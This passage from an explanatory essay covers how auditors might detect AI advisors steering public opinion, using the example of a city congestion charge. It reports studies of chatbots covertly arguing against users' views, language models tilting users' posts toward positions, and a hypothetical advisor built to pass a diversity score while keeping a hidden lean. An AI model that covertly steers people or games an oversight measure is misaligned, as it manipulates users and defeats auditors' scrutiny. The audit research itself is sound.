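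Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, studied specific facts instead, such as whether crime was rising and how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid. He relied partly on randomised experiments, which avoid the problem that informed people may already differ from uninformed people in other ways. He found that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise hold, and that general knowledge scores do not adequately capture this effect. But a single fact is much less than balanced information, and other experimenters have corrected people's factual beliefs and seen little change in their policy views.

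An auditor of AI influence would also need a survey from before the advisor launched. Once the best-informed drivers have got their facts from the advisor, any slant in those facts will carry over into the simulation's estimate of what everyone else would think if they were informed.

### Deliberative polls

Researchers can also inform ordinary citizens instead of simulating informed ones. James Fishkin of Stanford University began developing a method for this, called deliberative polling, in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so researchers can account for news events and the effect of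 being asked twice.

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports that 175 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing policy in Philadelphia in June 2025, while another 502 formed the control group. The participants considered 65 policy proposals. Democrats' support for one election proposal rose from less than half to 57% (Spotlight PA, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *175 Pennsylvanians discussed controversial policies* (2025) reports that the share of participants dissatisfied with American democracy fell from 75% to 54%. That drop in dissatisfaction may be due as much to the friendly weekend as to the briefing. The organisers covered participants' travel and hotels and paid them for their time, according to WHYY's *Gov. Shapiro visits Philly to kick off ‘deliberative polling’ experiment*.

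A 2019 national event in Dallas with 523 participants produced much larger shifts. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply.

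Good information can evidently change opinion by far more than six points, so a large shift among an advisor's users is not in itself a sign of steering. But a deliberative poll provides only a rough standard for judging a small shift. If 60% of 175 participants end up supporting the congestion charge, the margin of error is 7.3 points, so the auditor can't tell whether a country at 56% has yet to reach the informed level of support or has already passed it. Using participants' earlier answers would narrow the margin somewhat. Cutting it to 3 points only by adding participants would mean housing about 1,000 people in hotels.

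Deciding what counts as balanced is a deeper difficulty. In Dallas, experts from both parties vetted the briefing materials. According to Bzdek, Fishkin explains the Republican shift by saying that participants had worried about immigrants' taxes and crime, then learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Both facts are relevant, but a briefing with more on wages or housing might have been just as accurate and moved people less. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the organisers are trying to be fair, but they face the same choice he does when he decides what to investigate.

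A "balanced" briefing on the congestion charge could give supporters and opponents equal space, or it could give each claim the weight that the evidence supports. If nine out of ten studies find that such charges cut traffic, equal space will leave people less confident of this than they should be. Weighing the evidence avoids this problem, but it makes participants' views depend on whoever weighed it, which is the complaint about the advisor. Having both sides approve the briefing is a reasonable safeguard on questions that already have organised sides, but it offers less protection against something that both sides overlook.

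Participants also meet people unlike themselves, listen to a moderator and may not want to be the only one in the room who disagrees. The comparison with the control group therefore measures the effect of the whole weekend, not just the information. To isolate the effect of the briefing, an auditor would need another randomly chosen group who read it at home.

### Predicting change under a neutral system

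An AI company could make this kind of comparison before releasing a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a new recommender would change its users' tastes, and penalising the recommender in training if those tastes would differ too much from the ones users would have developed under a neutral recommender.

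They represent a user's tastes at a given moment as a list of numbers, u, and an item of content as another list, x. The value of the item to the user is u·x, which is large when the lists match. The researchers train a model on records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. The model learns to infer tastes from choices and to predict how those tastes will change. The researchers can then simulate how the same people would respond to a recommender that nobody has released yet.

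The neutral comparison is harder to define. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would like to know how tastes would develop in someone who had access to all content and could take it all in. Since no such person exists, they use a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They measure how far a system departs from these by adding up, over time:

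x·u(under the system) − x·u(under random recommendations)

Here x is what the user chose under the system being tested. The total is large if people value what the system shows them only because the system has changed them.

The researchers penalise such changes by training the recommender to please three versions of each user at once: the user as the recommender has shaped them, the user as they were at the start, and the user as they would have become under random recommendations. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated histories. "Short-sighted" systems aim only at the next choice, while "long-term" ones plan ahead.

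| System | Value to the user as changed | Value to the original user | Value to the user under random recommendations | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system scored highest when judged by the preferences it had induced in its users, but lowest when judged by the preferences of users it had not influenced. It moved users with similar initial tastes toward a narrow range of preferences where their choices were more predictable, which made engagement easier to raise. The penalty largely prevented this, though it reduced engagement by about 30%.

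These scores use the simulated users' true tastes, which no company could observe in real people. When the researchers trained the systems on their predictive model instead, the long-term system with the penalty still scored 15.52 on true tastes, compared with 3.36 without it. The predictive model ranked the two correctly, but it gave the unpenalised system 7.17, more than twice its true score. An auditor using the predictive model could have identified the worse system but would have badly underestimated how bad it was.

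All of this happened in a simulation that the researchers designed so that a long-term recommender would gain by changing people's tastes. They acknowledge that real people are more complicated, partly because what people want also depends on their beliefs about the world. The method also depends on an assumption about how tastes lead to choices.

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because random recommendations don't show whether a change is legitimate. They argue that designers have to know people's preferences about their own preferences to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that "causal analysis alone won't cut it".

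The objection is even stronger for an advisor. A random advisor might answer Maria's questions about the congestion charge with passages drawn at random from everything written about it, including rumours and press releases. A good advisor would quickly direct her to the best studies, and her opinion might end up far from where random passages would have left it. Penalising a system for that difference would mean penalising it for informing her well. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, and they treat a large difference as a reason to investigate.

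Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender let users see and correct the preferences it has inferred. An advisor could likewise tell Maria that she now seems to care more about air quality than about commuting costs, and ask whether she agrees. The test would then take into account whether she endorses the change, though the advisor may have influenced that too.

### Giving people different advisors

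Even if people disagree about what counts as balanced information, an auditor can still compare advisors. The auditor could randomly assign some people an advisor that leans towards the congestion charge and others an advisor that leans against it. Because the groups start out alike, their average opinions should converge if both advisors lead people to the same evidence, and diverge if people simply follow their advisor. Individuals may still disagree because their values differ.

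The result has two parts. The shared movement is the average of the two final figures minus the starting figure, and the movement with the advisor is half the gap between the groups. Starting from 50% support, the auditor might find:

| Support with the favourable advisor | Support with the hostile advisor | Shared movement | Movement with the advisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 55% | 6 points | 1 point |
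| 62% | 50% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 62% | 38% | 0 points | 12 points |

Only the shared movement could reflect learning. This split assumes that the two advisors push equally hard, which an auditor would have to check.

We can do the calculation roughly for the voice experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues. The AI moved opinions 0.96 points towards its side when it argued for "not far enough" and 0.38 points when it argued for "too far". People therefore mostly followed whichever AI they got, moving an average of 0.67 points towards its side. Half the difference, 0.29 points, is the movement towards "not far enough" that both groups shared. This shared movement, like the shift among people whose AI had no assigned position, could reflect either stronger arguments on one side or a leaning in GPT-4o.

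Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found something similar in their election experiments. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. Roughly one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, so the evidence presented for the two sides was not of equal quality.

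Two groups can diverge after one conversation even if everybody reasons well, because each has heard only one side's case. A better design lets everybody hear both advisors, in random order. Suppose people think it 50% likely that the charge will reduce traffic. The favourable advisor presents evidence four times as likely to exist if the charge works, and the hostile one presents evidence twice as likely to exist if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, people who hear the favourable case first go from 50% to 80% and then down to 67%. Those who hear the hostile case first go from 50% to 33% and then up to 67%. If the groups still differ after hearing both, their opinions depend on which advisor they heard first, and the evidence can't account for that. The auditor should measure again some weeks later, since people may remember the latest conversation better.

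Most chatbots don't openly advocate for a side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

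Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. On this policy, people hardly followed the covert advisor, which is the most reassuring result so far. The result rules out a large effect over eight weeks more convincingly than a small one. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. Even after adjusting for earlier answers that correlated at 0.9 with later ones, the figure would be about 0.05. The chatbot also argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a commercial advisor with a constant leaning would push everyone the same way, perhaps for years.

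Kalla's test, like any that uses differing advisors, can't reveal a leaning that all the chatbots share. Suppose three companies' advisors all play down what the charge costs commuters. Support rises from 50% to 56% in every group, and the auditor sees the convergence expected if people were learning. This is a realistic worry because models from different companies often have similar biases. Instructing one model to argue the other side only partly solves the problem, since it may argue that side badly, as GPT-4o seemed to when it defended the view that feminism had gone too far.

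The remedy is to include information that does not come from an AI. An auditor could assign some people to each advisor and others to none, then send all of them to the same deliberative poll. If the advisors taught people roughly what they would learn at the poll, users' opinions will barely change there, and people without an advisor will shift toward the users' views. If the advisors left out the commuters' case, users' opinions will move back after they hear it. But the people who write the poll's briefing could not rely on the advisors to decide what is balanced.

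## Does a loss of diversity reveal steering?

If every company's advisor shares a leaning, comparing the advisors won't reveal it. But the leaning might still show if people who used to disagree about the congestion charge come to think alike. Opinion diversity is how spread out or varied a population's opinions are, by a stated measure. An auditor can track it with ordinary surveys, without using a control group or a balanced briefing, or having to decide whether the charge is a good idea. Some researchers therefore treat a loss of diversity as an early sign that AI is narrowing what people believe.

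### Four measures

Suppose a survey asks people where they stand on the charge, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer:

variance = average of (x − mean)²

Shannon entropy ignores the order of the answers and depends only on how evenly people divide among them. If a share p₁ gives the first answer, p₂ the second and so on, the entropy is:

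H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of the answers is 0 bits when everybody gives the same answer. With five possible answers, it is highest, at 2.32 bits, when 20% of people choose each one.

To calculate the average pairwise distance, the auditor measures how far apart the two people in every possible pair are, then averages the results. In a survey, the distance can be the difference between their two answers. For written work, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − k, where k is a score for how similar two texts are. If any two different answers count as 1 apart, the average is the chance that two random people disagree. This is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is the share of people who gave a particular answer.

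| Share giving answers 1 to 5 | Variance | Entropy | Average gap between two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2.00 | 2.32 bits | 1.60 |
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 4.00 | 1.00 bit | 2.00 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 1.39 | 2.01 bits | 1.25 |

If a country moved from the first row to the second by splitting into two hostile camps, the variance of its opinions would double and their entropy would fall by more than half. An auditor should therefore choose a measure before seeing the data, or it will be too easy to pick the one that gives the expected answer.

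The fourth measure, lineage diversity, is for ideas that people mention in conversation. It comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the most ambitious attempt so far to connect AI with a loss of diversity. They arrange concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and general ones nearer the root. "Congestion charge" and "bus lane" might both sit on a branch for urban transport, for example. For any two concepts, the auditor finds the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree holds T concepts and that branch holds B, then:

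lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log T

Take a tree of 10,000 concepts. If random pairs from people's conversations share only the root, T ÷ B is always 1 and the score is 1. If the pairs all fall within one branch of 100 concepts, T ÷ B is 100 and the score is 0.5. If everybody mentions the same single concept, the score is 0.

Repetition has a large effect on this score. If 1 pair in 100 consists of the same concept twice and the other 99 pairs are completely unrelated, the score drops to 0.5. A war or an election that gets many people asking about the same thing could lower the score without changing anyone's opinion.

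### Evidence that goes round in a circle

Qiu and colleagues worry about a feedback loop. Developers train AI models on what people write and which answers they prefer, so the models pick up people's beliefs and repeat them to users. The users treat these beliefs as coming from an independent source and repeat them with more confidence, and developers train the next model on the result. Qiu and colleagues call it "lock-in" when a belief has become dominant and persistent and the alternatives have faded away.

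Their mathematical model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as how much a congestion charge would cut traffic. Each member regularly makes its own observation, which contains random error. Confidence in a belief is measured as precision, which is 1 divided by the belief's variance, so the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up. The people never talk to each other. They tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and tells everyone the result.

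The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁ before adding it to its own, and each person does the same with the AI's stated confidence, using λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the other party, and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. People don't account for their own beliefs already being part of the AI's.

Suppose there are 100 people (N = 101), each with one unit of evidence. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2, the AI counts 100 × 0.2 = 20 units from its users, and each user counts 0.2 × 20 = 4 units from the AI. Almost all of this is new to the user, because it comes from the 99 other people. But the AI then treats each user's 4 units as fresh evidence and counts 100 × 0.2 × 4 = 80 units. Each user gets back 16 units, then 64, then 256, although the 100 people started with only 100 units in total.

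If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.05, one unit of borrowed confidence comes back as a quarter of a unit, then a sixteenth, and keeps shrinking toward zero. In general, each trip round the loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief will converge on the truth if this factor is 1 or less, and that the probability of convergence on the truth is zero if it is more than 1. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real observations arrive at a steady rate, so new evidence soon has almost no effect and the errors in the earliest observations become permanent.

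With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually trust each member of a larger group less, so lock-in may not be as easy as this suggests for an advisor with 100 million users. A poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. An AI could likewise trust each user less as the group grows. If it gave each of its 100 users a weight of 1/100, the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Real people can also check facts, and AI systems can learn some things from sources other than human opinion. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real advisor, so it is unknown which side of the threshold the world is on.

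In the model, the spread of opinion shrinks towards zero both below the threshold, where everybody finds the truth, and above it, where everybody adopts the AI's mistake. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times just above the threshold, every run settled on a false value, and when they ran it just below, the runs converged on the true one. An auditor who does not already know the true value can't tell from the shrinking spread whether people are converging on the truth or on the AI's mistake.

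### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then tried the loop with language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with different views on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's statements and announced a summary. Each simulated person then revised their statement, following an instruction about how much to trust the authority. Another model placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

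Opinion narrowed on all four topics and ended near an extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. The group began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9.

This result shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence of how readily people would agree. The simulated people were instructed to trust the authority and received no outside evidence that might have corrected them. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence. An authority that only averaged the group's views would have left the average near 0.5, so the move to 0.9 may have come from the leanings of GPT-4.1-Nano, which played every part.

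### What happened when GPT changed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which holds 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site giving access to ChatGPT. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated because they began with the same 75 characters as many others. They then used AI models to list the concepts in the remaining conversations and pick out the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main test measured the lineage diversity of these value-laden concepts in users' own messages.

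The researchers expected diversity to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever the site switched to a GPT version trained on newer human data. To test the second prediction, they fitted a curve to the diversity scores on each side of a switch and compared the slopes at the switch date. This method, called a regression kink design, has no unexposed group for comparison. It assumes that other influences, such as the mix of users, change smoothly and so would not bend the curve on exactly that day.

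The first expectation held for only one of the two model families. The lineage diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. The GPT-3.5 result also depended on the measure. A second score based on the same tree of concepts fell, and so did lineage diversity when the researchers included all concepts, not only value-laden ones.

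The second expectation was better supported. At all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5, the main measure turned downwards. Other measures mostly agreed, but for the last GPT-3.5 switch the results were weaker, and entropy pointed upwards. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, allowing for their language, the length of their conversations and other differences. All six measures in this analysis linked version changes to lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not (p = 0.07). The agreement between the six is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures overlap and draw on much the same conversations.

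Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. They say they have not ruled out every other influence that changes over time and aren't certain why diversity drops when chatbot versions change. They also suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more things to do with a chatbot. Greater use was associated with more diversity among light users and less among heavy users. The researchers suspect that people who find the chatbot unhelpful stop using it, which would distort the pattern for light users.

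Even a confirmed drop in diversity would not establish its cause. A new version of GPT differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer human training data. If it refused more political requests, for example, people would stop making them, and diversity would fall without any feedback loop. Lineage diversity also measures what people talk about, not what they think of it. Requests to ChatGPT for arguments for or against a congestion charge all add "congestion charge" to the tree. If all the opponents became supporters but kept discussing the same subjects, lineage diversity would stay the same.

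### Experiments on writing and opinion

Experiments make it easier to see whether AI is what makes people more alike. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to write very short stories or to suggest explanations for strange events, such as the stars disappearing one by one. People writing alone blamed aliens, a huge cloud, or an artist erasing an illusion. An AI model gave three variations on dark matter drifting across the galaxy. When everyone who had help used the same model, their texts generally became more alike as the share of people with help grew, even though human judges rated the texts more highly. (The researchers simulated that growth by mixing texts from people who had worked with and without AI.)

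This loss of diversity depended on how the AI took part. When it only supplied ideas and people did the writing, the explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, though the stories were slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of personas instead of one model also raised diversity in most settings. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also found that varied personas helped. It repeated, with modifications, an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI ideas had made people's stories more similar, and found that ideas from varied personas did not have this effect. The new study had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, but its estimates are precise enough that an effect as large as the original one is unlikely.

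However, similar writing does not always mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined computer code that people submitted to contests on the site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike. More programmers also set their random number generators to start from 42, a habit that comes from a joke in a Douglas Adams novel and that AI models seem to have reinforced. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged. Similarly, an auditor who compared the wording of letters to newspapers about the congestion charge could mistake a shared writing assistant for a shared opinion.

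Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy, such as live facial recognition by police, in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions about their reasoning and was instructed not to push them either way. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

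Discussion brought people closer together in every condition. On a seven-point scale, the distance between the two most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.56 after the chatbot. Each fall was statistically significant, but the differences between them may not have been. An auditor with no control group might have attributed the whole 0.56 to the chatbot, even though the distance shrank by two-thirds as much among people who had only watched a video.

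Li and colleagues acknowledge that opinion change after using the chatbot could reflect either careful thought or "undesirable AI steering". They think systematic steering is unlikely because opinions in all three conditions changed by about the same amount overall (0.73 to 0.79 points) and in the same direction on average. This reasoning is sensible, and it relies on the size and direction of the changes, which a diversity score does not measure.

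Someone can also set out to reduce diversity. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes an experiment with 811 people in which a chatbot tried to moderate their views on American support for Ukraine. It reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the effect lasted at least a month. The control chatbot confirmed whatever people already thought, so some of the difference may come from that group becoming more extreme. Many would welcome the result, but the chatbot was meant to narrow people's views, and a fall in spread alone would look the same if they had moderated those views after reading better evidence.

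### Agreement through learning

Suppose three voters think it 20%, 50% and 80% likely that the charge would cut traffic. They then hear about two independent pilot studies, each with a result four times as likely if such charges work as if they don't. By Bayes's rule, their estimates rise to 80%, 94% and 98%. The gap between the most and least sceptical falls from 60 points to 18, entirely because they learned from the evidence. Deliberative polls can bring people's views closer in the same way, as the one in Dallas did.

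Now suppose there was only one pilot study, but the advisor repeated it and the voters, like Maria, counted it more than once. If they counted it as two studies, their estimates again rise to 80%, 94% and 98%. The evidence justified only 50%, 80% and 94%, a gap of 44 points between the lowest and highest. Variance, entropy and average distance are the same in both cases because the voters' opinions are the same. To tell the cases apart, the auditor has to find out how many studies there were.

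### Steering that leaves diversity alone

A diversity score can also miss steering completely. In the table below, people again answer on the scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

| Shares before | Shares after | Mean answer | Variance | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% | 2.1 to 3.9 | 1.39, unchanged | 2.01 bits, unchanged |
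| 60%, 40%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 1.4 to 3.3 | 0.24 to 1.21 | 0.97 to 1.97 bits |

In the first case, support for the charge rises from 15% to 70%. The second set of shares is the first in reverse, so entropy, which depends only on the sizes of the shares, stays the same. Variance and the average gap between two people don't change either, because reversing a scale preserves the distance between any two people.

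The second case could result from personalised steering. Everyone starts out opposed to the charge. The advisor uses the argument that works best on each person, but some people are easier to persuade than others, so they move one, two or three steps towards supporting it. Nobody moves the other way, but entropy doubles and variance rises fivefold. An auditor who expected steering to make opinions more alike would mistake this for healthy debate.

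An advisor could also push different people in opposite directions. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good or bad for society, with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. In 1,291 sessions, the topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted word for word. Writers interviewed afterwards said they had felt fully in control. If half a country wrote with an assistant that favoured the congestion charge and half with one that opposed it, steering could push the two halves apart and so increase diversity.

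Timing causes another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the average pairwise distance in a population when a share x of people use an AI:

diversity = (1 − x)² × distance among non-users + x² × distance among users + 2x(1 − x) × distance between users and non-users

Suppose 20% of non-users support the charge, and the advisor raises this to 80% among its users. Two random non-users have a 32% chance of disagreeing, and so do two random users, but a user and a non-user have a 68% chance. When half the country uses the advisor, the formula gives 0.25 × 32% + 0.25 × 32% + 0.5 × 68% = 50%. Diversity rises from 32% to 50% as the first half of the population adopts the advisor, then falls back to 32% as the second half does. Support has by then gone from 20% to 80%, but an auditor who compared only the beginning and the end would find no change in diversity.

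These problems get worse if a company makes the score a target. Suppose a regulator requires companies to keep the entropy of their users' opinions from falling, and a company trains its advisor to meet that standard. An advisor that caused the reversal in the table would pass. If the regulator measured the variety of people's writing instead, the company could pass by giving its advisor a dozen personas, such as an economist and a worried parent, who all favoured the charge. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training would reward any system that kept the score up, including one with a leaning that the score does not measure.

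### When to be suspicious

A fall in diversity is most useful as a warning of steering when no new evidence can explain it. An auditor could choose a set of policy questions in advance, for example 100, and have independent experts record each year which ones had important new studies or events. If users' opinions converge mainly on the questions with new evidence, learning is a reasonable explanation. If they converge just as fast on the others, the auditor needs another test to find out why.

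The survey should also ask people how sure they are. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, lock-in makes people much more confident than the evidence justifies. If users grow steadily surer about a question despite years without new evidence, the advisor may be repeating their own opinions back to them. For comparison, the survey should include people who don't use the advisor.

The warning could still be false, because old evidence may be new to the people who hear it. An advisor that told drivers about a ten-year-old study could bring them into agreement honestly. The next step is therefore to send some of those people to a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes a related approach. It measured the spread of opinions before and after conversations with language models, and also found that the shifts in opinion were similar to those at deliberative polls. That similarity is better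 evidence of learning than any change in the spread.

If diversity holds steady, however, the auditor can conclude very little, because a shift that could decide a referendum may barely change it. When support for the congestion charge rises from 50% to 56%, the chance that two random people disagree about it falls only from 50% to 49.3%.

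## Can the advisor's answers be tested for a consistent push?

A push that barely changes the spread of opinion may still be visible in what the advisor writes. An auditor can test the advisor instead of the public, looking for directional bias, which is a consistent push in its outputs towards one side of a question. Such an output audit takes days instead of years, needs no control group, and can find a leaning before a company releases the advisor. It shows what people would be exposed to but can't show whether that would change their minds.

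The auditor gives the advisor matched inputs from both sides of an issue, scores the outputs and checks whether they shift towards one side overall. Suppose the auditor asks two advisors to polish 100 posts that support the congestion charge and 100 that oppose it, and scores every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The supporting posts start at an average of 0.75 and the opposing ones at 0.25. The first advisor moves them to 0.85 and 0.15. This makes both sides sound more strident, but the changes of +0.10 and −0.10 average out to zero, so the advisor has no directional bias. The second moves the supporting posts to 0.85 and leaves the opposing ones at 0.25, so its directional bias is +0.05. Because language models rarely give the same answer twice, the auditor should repeat each request several times and vary its wording.

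### Opinions, edits, facts and omissions

An advisor can favour one side in several ways, and a test for one of them can miss the others.

| What the auditor tests | Matched test for the congestion charge | Sign of a push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated opinion | Ask repeatedly, in different words, whether the city should have a charge | The advisor takes one side far more often |
| Edits | Ask for improvements to equally strong posts for and against | The posts move the same way on average |
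| Choice of facts | Ask for background to posts from each side | One side's posts get more supporting evidence |
| Omission | Compare answers to a neutral question with a list of the main considerations | The cost to commuters goes missing more often than the cleaner air |

A chatbot's stated opinions are the easiest thing to test, but the results can be misleading. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, points out that political questionnaires have their own calibration biases and that users seldom make a chatbot pick from a fixed list of answers. Rozado therefore added three other measures to the questionnaires, including a comparison of AI-written text with the language of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. All four measures showed most chatbots leaning left.

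An advisor's lean can come more from the facts it looks up than from any opinion in the model itself. In Convovo's study, Grok nearly always picked Republicans and GPT nearly always picked Democrats when both could search the web. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, the researcher Tapan Parikh then switched off search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three, so an audit without search would have missed its Republican lean. Parikh suggests that GPT's lean came from the model and Grok's largely from what it searched for and found. IBTimes UK reports that Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime, and GPT for their positions on healthcare and abortion.

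Omission is the hardest to test, because the auditor has to know what a full answer would contain. It can also have innocent causes. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reproduces part of Adam Johnson's conversation with ChatGPT about his ballot in West Virginia. On immigration, ChatGPT listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions, but said that her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less detail. A scorer would find that answer lopsided, even if ChatGPT had reported everything both candidates had put on record.

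### What nine models did to people's posts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of edits. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with AI. The researchers imitated that feature with nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). They used Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, as well as one-sentence arguments on eight topics, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They instructed the models to improve the Twitter posts and turn the arguments into posts, preserving the user's voice and meaning in both tasks.

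The researchers scored each text with five embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. With each model, they compared the text with the average of the human texts in favour and the average of those against. The combined score ran from 0 to 1 and put 87% of the human posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. They measured bias as the score after editing minus the score before. In the main analysis, they dropped edits that had switched sides, since a user would be unlikely to publish one.

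Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) describe Gemma 3 12B in the most detail. It significantly shifted the Twitter posts on every topic, moving those about atheism towards "against" and all the others towards "in favour". The other models mostly did the same. The researchers' summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

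Such agreement between families may come from training on much the same internet text. An edit audit can find a leaning that all the advisors share, because it compares the output with what the user wrote rather than with another company's product.

Some of this bias may not be political. Gemma moved posts towards "in favour" on both Clinton and Trump, so some of the shift may come from a tendency to sound positive about whatever a post discusses. That tendency can't explain the push against the death penalty. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that telling the models to take various ideological viewpoints moved the scores in the expected directions. For instance, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. Still, they acknowledge that their scoring may be inaccurate and recommend that future work involve human participants.

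They also tested whether a model's stated opinion predicts how it edits. They asked each model to write a statement on every topic, beginning with a phrase like "I believe that", and scored it in the same way. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models' statements were favorable when they were asked directly, but their edits tended to tilt other people's posts against it. A company could therefore train its advisor to answer every direct question about the congestion charge with perfect balance, and the advisor could still tilt people's letters to the newspaper when it edits them.

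### How a small push could grow

If a post reaches readers with a slight tilt, those readers may change their views slightly and write their own posts, which the AI tilts again. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a version of a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion that contacts appear to hold

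The weight λ is stubbornness. Without AI, contacts appear to hold the opinions they really hold. With AI editing, each of them instead appears to hold this opinion:

apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

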